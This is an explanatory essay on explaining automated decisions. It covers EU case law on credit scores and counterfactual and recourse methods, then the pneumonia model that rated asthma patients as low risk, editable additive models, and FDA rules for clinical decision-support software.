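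The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. Under the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the profile used against CK differed from the result it gave her. The judgment does not discuss particular explanation methods, but a company that relies on a post-hoc approximation risks describing something other than what it applied. For example, LIME might identify income as the main factor when the model in fact depended on credit history.

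The judges made one practical suggestion, that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The invented lender could tell an applicant that "an income of 68 would have brought approval" or that "each extra thousand of income adds half a point". Shapley values fit this suggestion less well. In the lender's additive formula, a Shapley value of −10 for income shows that the applicant would gain 10 points by earning the average income. When inputs interact, however, the value is an average over many hypothetical applicants and no longer describes the effect of any one change.

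Article 15 also grants a right to check the data, which the court treats as separate from the right to an explanation. In the EU, the applicant whose income a clerk mistyped can therefore ask for a copy of the recorded data, even if the explanation doesn't mention income.

### Claims of trade secrecy

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list.

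CK may therefore never see the formula, but someone other than the company can compare it with the explanation she received. This protects her less than being able to check the formula herself, but it would have revealed the mismatch in her case.

Earlier national rulings had often required less. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes a common compromise in which companies disclosed the categories of data and the main factors but kept source code and exact parameters secret. An Amsterdam appeal court required only the overall weights, which are the same for every applicant. That no longer seems enough, because the 2025 judgment gives people a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and their own result.

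### When a score counts as a decision

These duties apply only to fully automated decisions, and this used to leave a gap in lending. A credit agency could say that it only supplied a score. The lender, which made the decision, could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice closed the gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The judges ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. The agency must then provide the explanation. This is why CK could pursue Dun & Bradstreet even though the phone company had turned her away.

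The ruling leaves room for argument about how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. An underwriter who seriously reconsiders each case may take the decision outside Article 22, while one who almost always follows the score probably does not. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) points out that the judges also did not address whether people can test the system that scored them.

### SCHUFA's simpler score

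SCHUFA has since introduced a scorecard that lets people work out their own score. It launched on 17 March 2026, as Fiedler reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026). According to SCHUFA, the score is the sum of points for twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999, and consumers and businesses see the same number. The old method used about 250 data points, according to the law firm PwC Legal.

PwC Legal also gives the points for one criterion, payment defaults. Someone with no defaults gets 264. Someone who has just settled one gets 100, which rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two. Someone with an unsettled default gets no score. Anyone can work out from these figures, without explanation software, that waiting two years recovers 52 of the 164 lost points, or about a third.

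Reports of a simpler score are therefore right, but many businesses do not use it yet. In *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, SCHUFA says about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched, and it expects about half of its customers to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval, and the transition runs until the end of 2028. Until then, a lender may still use an old score even if the consumer has studied the new one.

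The new score has also drawn complaints. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses cases that advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. The centres chose striking cases, so the report cannot show how common the problems are. Some people could not find out why their rating had dropped when the system changed. One man with more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts objected to his score of 695. Another person wanted to correct the recorded age of their address and was told to supply an official certificate at their own expense.

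Other complaints came from people who understood the criteria and thought them unfair. They asked why moving house or switching to a cheaper provider should lower a score, or why having an old credit card should raise it. A 22-year-old objected that ordinary facts about being young were counted as risks. An interpretable model does not settle such disputes, but it makes them possible, because people cannot argue about a criterion such as the age of a credit card without knowing it exists.

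### Searching for the nearest approval

The suggestion about different data resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017. For a simple scorecard, anyone can find a counterfactual by hand. For other models, they treated the task as an optimisation problem, a search for the smallest change that produces the desired result:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

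Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is an altered version, f is the model and y′ is the target, a score of 60 for the lender. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the applicant's real data. The number λ sets the balance between them. The software starts with a small λ and raises it until the altered applicant's score is close enough to the target.

The distance d has to compare changes in thousands of income with changes in late payments. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by how much that input typically varies in the data:

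$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) for income is the median of people's distances from the median income. In this example, the lender's MADs are 15 for income, one for late payments and three for years of history. The applicant, who scored 46, has an income of 40, two late payments and three years of history. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a group of applicants whose incomes vary less, with a MAD of 10.

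| Altered applicant | Score | Distance (income MAD 15) | Distance (income MAD 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 68 | 60 | 1.87 | 2.80 |
| Ten years of history | 60 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| No late payments, income of 48 | 60 | 2.53 | 2.80 |
| No late payments | 56 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Clearing both late payments is a fairly small change, but it leaves the applicant four points short, so the search rejects it. With the first set of applicants, the nearest approval is at an income of 68. With a small λ of 0.01, the search would stop at an income of about 54.7 and a score of 53.3, because a larger raise would increase the distance more than it reduced the penalty. With λ at 1, it stops at a score less than a tenth of a point below 60.

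Adding up absolute changes, instead of squaring them, favours explanations that alter few inputs. The best explanation here alters only one, but which one depends on how much other people's incomes vary. With the more uniform applicants, the smallest change that leads to approval is instead to ten years of history, although neither the applicant nor the formula has changed. Counterfactuals need a measure of distance, though no baseline, and whoever sets that measure can change the explanation.

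### From a counterfactual to a plan

An applicant cannot gain seven years of credit history by next spring. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore limited the search to things a person can do:

$$\min_{a}\;\mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)\ge 60,\quad a\in A(x)$$

This time the search is for an action a, a set of changes to the applicant's data. The set A(x) contains only the actions open to this applicant. It can hold age fixed, let the number of late payments fall but not below zero, and let education rise but never fall. Cost can be measured in percentiles, so a raise from the 30th to the 50th percentile of income has a cost of 20, however much money that is. For linear models such as the lender's, standard software for integer programming (optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers) can find the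 lowest-cost action or prove that there is none.

Suppose the applicant wants a loan within a year. In that time, both late payments can drop off their record, their history will grow to four years, and they could raise their income to 50 at most. Removing the late payments and adding a year of history brings the score to 58, and raising their income to 44 adds the last two points. Advising the applicant to pay on time for a year and raise their income by 10% is much more useful than telling them to earn 70% more.

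Suppose the applicant lives on a fixed pension. Their score cannot pass 58 within the year, so they have no recourse until their history reaches five years. The nearest counterfactual, an income of 68, would not have shown this. Before adopting a model, a lender can run the same check on all its applicants to find out how many would have no way to get approved.

### Assumptions about what people can change

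Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that such advice assumes too readily that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant told to raise their income still has to find a way to do it, such as taking a second job, which might cause them to miss a bill. The advice also assumes that the spread of the data shows how hard each change is. The table shows how much the advice depends on that assumption, even though an applicant's chance of a raise does not improve when other people's incomes vary more.

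A third assumption is that the change affects only the loan, but someone whose income rises may also lose a welfare benefit. The last assumption is that the model will stay the same. If the lender raises its pass mark to 62 during the year, an applicant who followed the plan exactly and scored 60 will be refused.

Researchers have answered some of these objections. One response is to give people several varied counterfactuals and let them choose. Karimi and colleagues, whose work Huang and Grote discuss, search for actions while modelling their knock-on effects. If a higher income would also let the applicant clear one late payment, they need an income of only 58, not 68. But this requires a causal model of people's finances, which lenders rarely have. Finding out what each applicant can change also means collecting more information about their life. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy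 paradox, because a lender may have to intrude on people's lives in order to respect their choices.

### Showing that a decision was wrong

Recourse doesn't help CK if the company misjudged her. Wachter and colleagues thought that counterfactuals could also help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote argue that counterfactuals rarely reveal a faulty decision, even by the low standard of showing a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

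Counterfactuals work best in discrimination cases, but someone has to test the right one. A model might still refuse a Black woman if she were white or if she were a man, yet approve her if she were a white man. Testing one characteristic at a time would miss this. Five yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 31 different combinations.

Counterfactual explanations do less well when a generally accurate model is wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a health model that rates Yaojun as likely to develop chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. "If you were not vegan, your risk would be low" gives him grounds to object only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are connected.

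This is why Huang and Grote's proposal to let people test what-if questions includes help from a caseworker who knows the law and the model. They would limit the number of questions because someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer private data. They accept that the proposal would cost money and might help well-placed people game the system.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) apply a stricter test. They ask what evidence should make a lender reverse a decision by its own standards, and prove that common explanation methods do not supply it. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who scores 59.5 but approves an almost identical person, the counterfactual, who scores 60. If people this similar should be treated alike, one of the two decisions is wrong. But the mistake may be the approval,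 so the counterfactual does not prove that the refusal was wrong.

LIME shows even less. It might reveal that asking for a bigger loan raises an applicant's chance of approval, which seems wrong. If it is wrong, the model misestimates the chance of repayment for someone similar, but the error may be too small to change anyone's decision. The paper reaches a similar result for Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts about a person that are enough to keep the model's decision the same. In all these cases, the explanation reveals an error only if the person's intuition about how the model should behave is correct, and it may not be. For example, a person might expect a higher income to always improve the score, but very high earnings sometimes come from unstable self-employment.

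Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. If refusal is what the applicant's data warrant, 30 models are wrong. If approval is, 70 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least about a 30% chance of being wrong:

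$$P(\text{wrong})\ge\min\{P(\text{approve}),\,P(\text{refuse})\}$$

This is only a lower limit, and all 100 models could agree and still be wrong. It also doesn't show which decision is right, so it seems a better reason for human review than for automatic approval.

The second kind is an error in the data that changes the result. Correcting the mistyped income turns the refusal into an approval, and the lender could resist the change only by doubting its own model. The third kind is relevant information that the model never used, such as Yaojun's diagnosis or proof that the late payments were the bank's fault. The lender has no formula for such evidence, so the two sides would have to argue about how much it matters.

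Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three. The rights to correct data and to express a point of view clearly support the second and third. The claim about rival models is weaker, because it rests mainly on a general duty to reduce errors and would require a lender to build and check many models it never meant to use.

### What the defenders can answer

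The German results are narrower than the paper's title suggests. They concern whether a decision was accurate, and discrimination was deliberately left out. If changing only an applicant's race would have turned a refusal into an approval, the counterfactual shows how the model treated that applicant rather than a similar one. It can be strong evidence of discrimination even if the applicant would never have repaid the loan.

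Defenders also argue that a counterfactual is practical because it keeps the formula secret, is easy to produce for any model and is easy to understand. Huang and Grote cite research suggesting that children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how the past could have gone differently. Some critics of the right to explanation would rather have independent bodies certify that models are safe. Huang and Grote reply that this leaves the individual with nothing to do. *Beyond Explanation* makes a similar point about audits. A finding that a system disadvantages one group by 3% does not help a member of that group contest their own refusal.

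A counterfactual seems to be a good explanation of a decision but usually poor evidence for challenging it. The 2025 judgment is consistent with this, because it treats access to the data as separate from the right to an explanation.

### Explaining or justifying

Górski objects that technical explanations address the wrong question. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects the two, not a description of how the judge's neurons fired. A Polish judge who relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks that a bank should not be able to justify a decision simply by citing a credit agency's score either.

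Without such reasons, he argues, the right to an explanation becomes a "regulatory fiction", because companies comply on paper and consumers learn nothing they can use. His evidence includes studies in which lawyers struggled with the output of explanation software. The invented lender could not justify a refusal with "income: −10" alone. It would have to state the income it recorded, explain why that income makes this loan hard to repay, and identify the rule or policy that makes this a ground for refusal.

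A justification would give applicants more to argue with than a list of factors. Many of the complaints about SCHUFA's new score were requests for one, since people could see that moving house lowered their score but not why it should. The risk is that a justification can be persuasive but untrue. A bank could write a careful argument about income when its model had rejected the applicant because of a short credit history. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. Drafting them this way increases that risk. A justification satisfies the 2025 judgment only if it describes what the company actually applied, so it has to build on a faithful technical explanation.

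### The new rules for consumer credit

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers in the EU have had a more specific right under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive. Whenever a lender's assessment of a borrower involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can demand human intervention. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

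Górski emphasises the word "involves" in the directive. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender can try to avoid it by having an underwriter approve each result, but this does not avoid the directive. The directive also places the duty on the lender, so the borrower does not have to pursue a credit agency first. For credit, it largely replaces the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, because that right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one.

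The directive also requires that the information lenders use be relevant and accurate, concern the person's finances, and be necessary and proportionate to the loan. A borrower who learns that a lender used something else therefore has a legal argument. But the directive does not define "logic", so disputes about what counts as an explanation will probably continue to depend on the GDPR cases. An ordinary phone contract is also not usually a credit agreement, so someone in CK's position would still have to rely on the GDPR.

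The *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) put the directive into German law in May 2026. According to vzbv, the act also adds a section to the federal data protection law, in force since November, that sets transparency requirements for credit scores and the data behind them. People still enforce their rights through the GDPR, and vzbv questions whether the new section covers every outside credit score.

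In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new text would list the situations in which companies may make fully automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make automated refusals easier to defend, but people could still ask for human intervention and contest the result. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

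## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Credit law requires lenders to state accurately what a model counted against an applicant. In medicine, an accurate explanation is not enough, because a model can describe past patients correctly, in a form any doctor can follow, and still endanger future patients. The best-known example comes from pneumonia research in the 1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues revisited in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

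### A rule about asthma

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and elsewhere wanted to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment would save money and spare low-risk patients the dangers of a hospital stay. One of their data sets covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. It recorded 46 facts about each patient, including age, asthma, blood pressure and X-ray findings.

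The doctors on the project wanted a model whose "low risk" patients had a death rate of no more than about 1%. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), trained sets of if-then rules and tested them on 4,352 of the patients. The most accurate set classified about 90% of them correctly, but it gave a low-risk rating to 422 of the 451 patients who died. A set that met the doctors' target was right only 45% of the time, because it rated most survivors as high risk.

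According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule-learning software also found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that it more than made up for the extra danger from asthma. Neither the 1995 paper nor the project's main comparison of methods, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues' *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), mentions the rule. The story therefore depends on the 2015 account, though Caruana had worked on the project and the 2015 model found the same pattern in the same records. The explanation about intensive care is plausible but harder to check, because the 46 facts did not include treatment.

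The project's most accurate models were neural networks. The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would score 0.5. On one of the project's data sets, a neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a scorecard does.

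The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they were more worried about patterns they could not see. For example, pregnant women might also get extra care, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

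### Why the test data did not reveal the danger

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, the records they kept back during training. In this case the held-out patients had gone to the same hospitals and received the same care as the patients in the training data. Those with asthma did die less often, so a model that predicted this scored better on the test.

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% will look perfect on the test data. If a hospital then uses it to send 1,000 such patients home, 200 of them die instead of 50. The model has estimated the first of these probabilities, but the decision depends on the second:

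$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{findings, usual hospital care})\qquad P(\text{death}\mid\text{findings, care at home})$$

More hospital records would not help, because they would all describe patients treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that their approach assumes that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption is wrong for asthma patients. Assigning patients to home or hospital at random would produce the right data, but the researchers ruled it out as unethical because it would send some severely ill people home.

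Cooper, Abraham and colleagues used better data in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005). They took records of 2,287 patients, some of whom had been treated at home, from a separate study that ran from 1991 to 1994. They counted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as bad outcomes, as well as deaths. That should include asthma patients whom intensive care saved from respiratory failure, but not those whom doctors sent to intensive care as a precaution.

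### Curves that add up

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA²M:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here E[y] is the patient's probability of dying, p, and g converts it into log odds, log(p/(1−p)), so that the terms can be added. The baseline β₀ reflects the average risk. Each f_j is a curve that shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the score. Each f_ij does the same for a pair of inputs and appears as a coloured grid. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

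The software learns the curves gradually, starting with all of them flat. It picks one input and fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only that input. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to the input's curve, then moves to the next input, and cycles through the inputs many times. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 resampled versions of the data and averaged the results, which also gave each curve error bars. The software then searched the remaining errors for interactions among all 1,035 possible pairs of inputs and kept ten, giving the finished model 56 terms.

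A doctor reads the model by finding the patient's place on each curve and adding the heights to a baseline of about −2.2, which is a 10% risk. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else moves the score, the total is −0.85, a 30% risk. If the patient also has asthma and the model has learned a value of −0.3 for it (an invented figure), the total falls to −1.15, a 24% risk.

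| Asthma term | Total | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| As learned, −0.3 | −1.15 | 24% |
| Removed, 0 | −0.85 | 30% |
| Redrawn by a doctor, +0.3 | −0.55 | 37% |

The model computes its score by adding up these contributions, so they are faithful by construction and don't need to be estimated with SHAP. The software, rather than an analyst, sets the baseline by centring every curve so that it averages zero across the training patients. This also lets a doctor delete a curve without shifting the average score.

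Caruana and colleagues compared five models on the pneumonia data, and the readable one was also the most accurate. They ran the same comparison on a second task, predicting which of about 300,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
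| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The differences in AUC between the pneumonia models are small. The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would put it roughly level with the GA²M. Much of the GA²M's lead over logistic regression came from the shapes of its curves. Its AUC fell by about 0.01 when the researchers gave it the age bands and other ranges that doctors had drawn up for the older model.

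The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check. Caruana and colleagues instead displayed the six terms that contributed most to the prediction for each of three patients. This can explain a prediction to a doctor, but a dangerous rule could go unnoticed among the terms not shown.

### Letting doctors edit the model

Changing a curve used to require programming. Wang, Kale and colleagues built GAM Changer (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022), a tool that lets people select part of a curve on screen and flatten it, smooth it or force it to rise. The tool logs all edits and can undo any of them.

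A physician and three researchers used the tool on the pneumonia model during a video call. They removed the effect of asthma, smoothed a sudden jump in risk between the ages of 86 and 87, and raised the predicted risk for people over 100, whom the model had rated about as safe as people 30 years younger. This last edit lowered accuracy on the test sample by 0.0004, because the sample reflected the original pattern and two survivors now counted as high risk.

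The group also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors had been waiting to see whether fever medicine worked, and flattened the dip so the model would not miss sick children. A large hospital planned to use an adapted version.

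Wang and colleagues then gave seven data scientists a lending model that gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since these applicants may have little experience of borrowing, but two of those five raised the score anyway. In their jobs, both had to remove odd patterns because of adverse action notices. One did not want to punish people for having no debt. The other worried that people could use the tool irresponsibly: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

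### Recent comparisons of accuracy

The common modern version of the GA²M is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as similar to that of leading opaque models.

The largest recent health comparison supports that. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues trained ten kinds of model to identify which of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey had had a heart attack. The EBM's AUC was 0.843, compared with 0.844 for the best model, a large neural network pre-trained for tables, and 0.841 for logistic regression. The choice of inputs mattered far more. Removing two that could be consequences of the heart attack, an earlier heart-disease diagnosis and a chest scan, had lowered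 every model's AUC by about 0.05. But the telephone survey covered only survivors, and the results may differ for hospital records.

Studies of hospital patients often use logistic regression as the interpretable model, and their results vary on how it compares with boosted trees. In *Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients*, boosted trees looked better than logistic regression in training, but both scored 0.728 on patients from outside the study's own data. In *Multicenter machine learning prediction of postoperative heart failure in elderly patients*, boosted trees scored 0.92 on outside patients and logistic regression scored 0.862. The logistic regression in that study fitted straight lines, and an additive model that fits curves might have closed some of that gap.

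Broader tests also don't guarantee that EBMs will be the most accurate choice. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular data sets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into classes, which is what predicting death requires. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. Opaque models are also improving. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), Cannistraci and Vogt found that one pre-trained model outperformed tuned boosted trees across 171 data sets, even with half its layers replaced by a simple linear step.

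A hospital can therefore expect an additive model to lose little or no accuracy on many tabular clinical datasets, but it should compare models on its own patients' data first.

### What a readable curve can hide

Someone without medical knowledge would see nothing odd about a negative value for asthma, and even experts can miss such patterns. The 2015 curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients got early care too. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s, although the project had interpretable models. Its rule sets averaged about 200 rules, which is a lot to check closely.

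Experts can also be wrong. The low risk for people over 100 may be a fluke of sparse data, or people who live that long may be unusually hardy. Held-out data cannot show which explanation is right, because they contain the same treatment effects as the training data. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that settling the question would take further causal analysis, and edited the curve as a precaution.

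Correlated inputs make the model's curves harder to interpret. One input in the pneumonia data counts how many of ten chronic conditions a patient has, including asthma. If asthma is a patient's only condition, it affects the prediction through both the asthma term and the change in the count's curve from zero to one, so neither curve alone shows its full effect.

Or suppose that asthma and wheezing always occurred together and jointly lowered the score by 0.3. The model could give −0.3 to asthma and nothing to wheezing, or +0.3 to asthma and −0.6 to wheezing, and every prediction would be the same. A doctor who saw the second version would find the asthma curve reassuring, even though the model still rated these patients as safer than average.

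For the same reason, deleting a term may not remove its effect. At the threshold Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose, the EBM detected 75% of past heart attacks in women and 89% in men. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the average gap from about 13 percentage points to four but didn't close it, because other inputs still carried some of the difference. Retraining without an input can make this worse, since the remaining curves can then absorb its effect.

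Adding information is sometimes the better repair. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that the asthma term would probably change sign if developers added the missing factor correlated with it and retrained the model. With a record of each patient's treatment, a model could in principle separate the danger of asthma from the benefit of intensive care. It would still need data on some asthma patients who had not received intensive care, but hospitals try to give that care to all of them.

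*FlagGAM* (2026), which introduces another additive model, warns against treating the model's learned rules as causal or diagnostic thresholds until experts in the field have validated them.

### Scans and doctors' notes

The approach works when each input, such as age, means something by itself. The brightness of one pixel in an X-ray does not, because the same spot can show rib in one patient and lung in another, so a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for that pixel. The pneumonia model did use X-rays, but only after radiologists had read them and trained staff had coded findings such as "lung collapse" as yes or no.

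Free text needs a similar conversion. The sepsis model reduced each child's main complaint to 83 yes-or-no keywords, including "pain", "fever" and "fall". Doctors can inspect the term for "fever", but a simple keyword search would treat "no fever" as a match. The curves can't show information that a person or program lost while preparing the inputs.

### What the duty not to harm adds

Lenders send credit notices to people they have refused. A low-risk rating looks like good news for an asthma patient, so a duty modelled on the credit notice would not require anyone to send the patient an explanation. If the patient did get a letter, "your asthma lowered your risk score" would be a specific and accurate reason.

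Caruana and colleagues say that the 1990s team rejected the neural networks to "do no harm". That duty applies before anyone uses the model, and it covers every pattern that could affect a patient, including those that produce favourable scores. It requires someone to ask what would happen if doctors acted on a pattern, and to have the power to change the model. Caruana (2017) states as a general rule that even with an AUC of 0.95, a medical model is unsafe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

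The duty also affects which mistakes to prefer. The physician who edited the sepsis model accepted more false alarms because a missed case can kill a child. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a prostate cancer model to reduce false alarms, which do more harm there. *GAM Changer* (2021), an earlier account of the tool, explains the edit for people over 100 similarly, as a way to avoid depriving older people of care without good evidence.

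But rejecting an accurate model can also harm patients. Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that even small gains in accuracy matter for a disease that puts about 1.2 million Americans in hospital each year. If an opaque model identified more of the patients who would otherwise die, a hospital would need a good reason to refuse it. The 1997 study proposed testing this by giving a prediction tool to some doctors at random and comparing how their patients fare. Such a trial measures what happens when doctors act on the predictions, which old hospital records cannot show.

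## Diagnostic software and the clinician's duty to check it

The pneumonia researchers examined their model before any hospital used it. US law also relies on a later check by the clinician who receives the software's advice about a particular patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate the software as a medical device if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice and the software meets three other conditions. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The exemption matters to developers because they may need FDA clearance or approval before selling a device.

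### The four criteria

Software must meet all four criteria to qualify. The examples below come from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance.

| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor | Summarising a radiologist's written findings | Measuring a nodule on the scan itself |
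| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Using a single blood glucose result | Using the readings of a continuous glucose monitor |
| 3. Supports a health professional or gives them recommendations | Ranking treatment options for an irregular heartbeat | Calculating an insulin dose for a patient to take |
| 4. Lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations | Listing treatments for kidney failure, with the guidelines and how the patient fits them | Listing follow-ups to a mammogram without making clear which information it used |

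The third criterion also excludes software that replaces or directs a professional's judgement. The fourth requires that the professional have time to think. A sepsis alarm fails the fourth because nobody is likely to review its reasoning before responding. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no alert appeared. The FDA says this bias gets worse when a decision is urgent.

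The FDA revised this guidance twice in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 6 January version replaced one from 2022 that had drawn criticism. The main relaxation is for software that gives one answer instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from this policy. The same program would remain under FDA oversight if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours.

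The National Law Review pointed out that the new text still excluded urgent software under the third criterion in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. The FDA corrected this in a second revision on 29 January by deleting the reference. The correction changes little for developers because urgent software still fails the fourth criterion.

### Inputs, logic and evidence

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients in the software or its labelling. They should also list the inputs and explain how to obtain them and why they are relevant. They should describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their own patients. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag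 anything missing or unexpected. These are recommendations, so developers may make independent review possible in another way.

The FDA says that the mammogram software in the table fails, even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and its labelling explains its purpose, users and outputs. The agency gives three reasons. Clinicians cannot tell which information the software takes from the patient's record or the radiologist's report. They do not know whether the developers tested it on separate data, or how cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity, and they cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

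A scorecard or a set of rules taken from published guidelines can easily meet these requests, because a clinician can compare each input with the rule that uses it. But the FDA does not rule out opaque models. It lists machine learning among the approaches a developer might describe, and it asks for the same background information whether or not the software is complex or proprietary. A developer could add a SHAP chart to the mammogram software to show the most influential variables. That would address the third problem but not the second, because a feature attribution doesn't show how the model was tested.

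This differs from the credit denial letter, in which a lender must name its main reasons but need not say how it validated its model. A refused applicant mostly needs to know what counted against them. A clinician also has to decide whether to believe the software, and the evidence behind it may matter more for that decision than the reasons for one result. But full disclosure does not guarantee that advice is safe. The pneumonia model could have come with clear inputs, readable logic and good test results and still have rated asthma patients as low risk.

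### Why image software falls outside the exemption

Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, however well the developer explains it, because the first criterion depends on what the software analyses. The FDA counts X-rays, scans and pathology slides as medical images, along with ordinary photographs that software analyses for a medical purpose. Software that works from a radiologist's report can qualify, unless it also analyses the scan.

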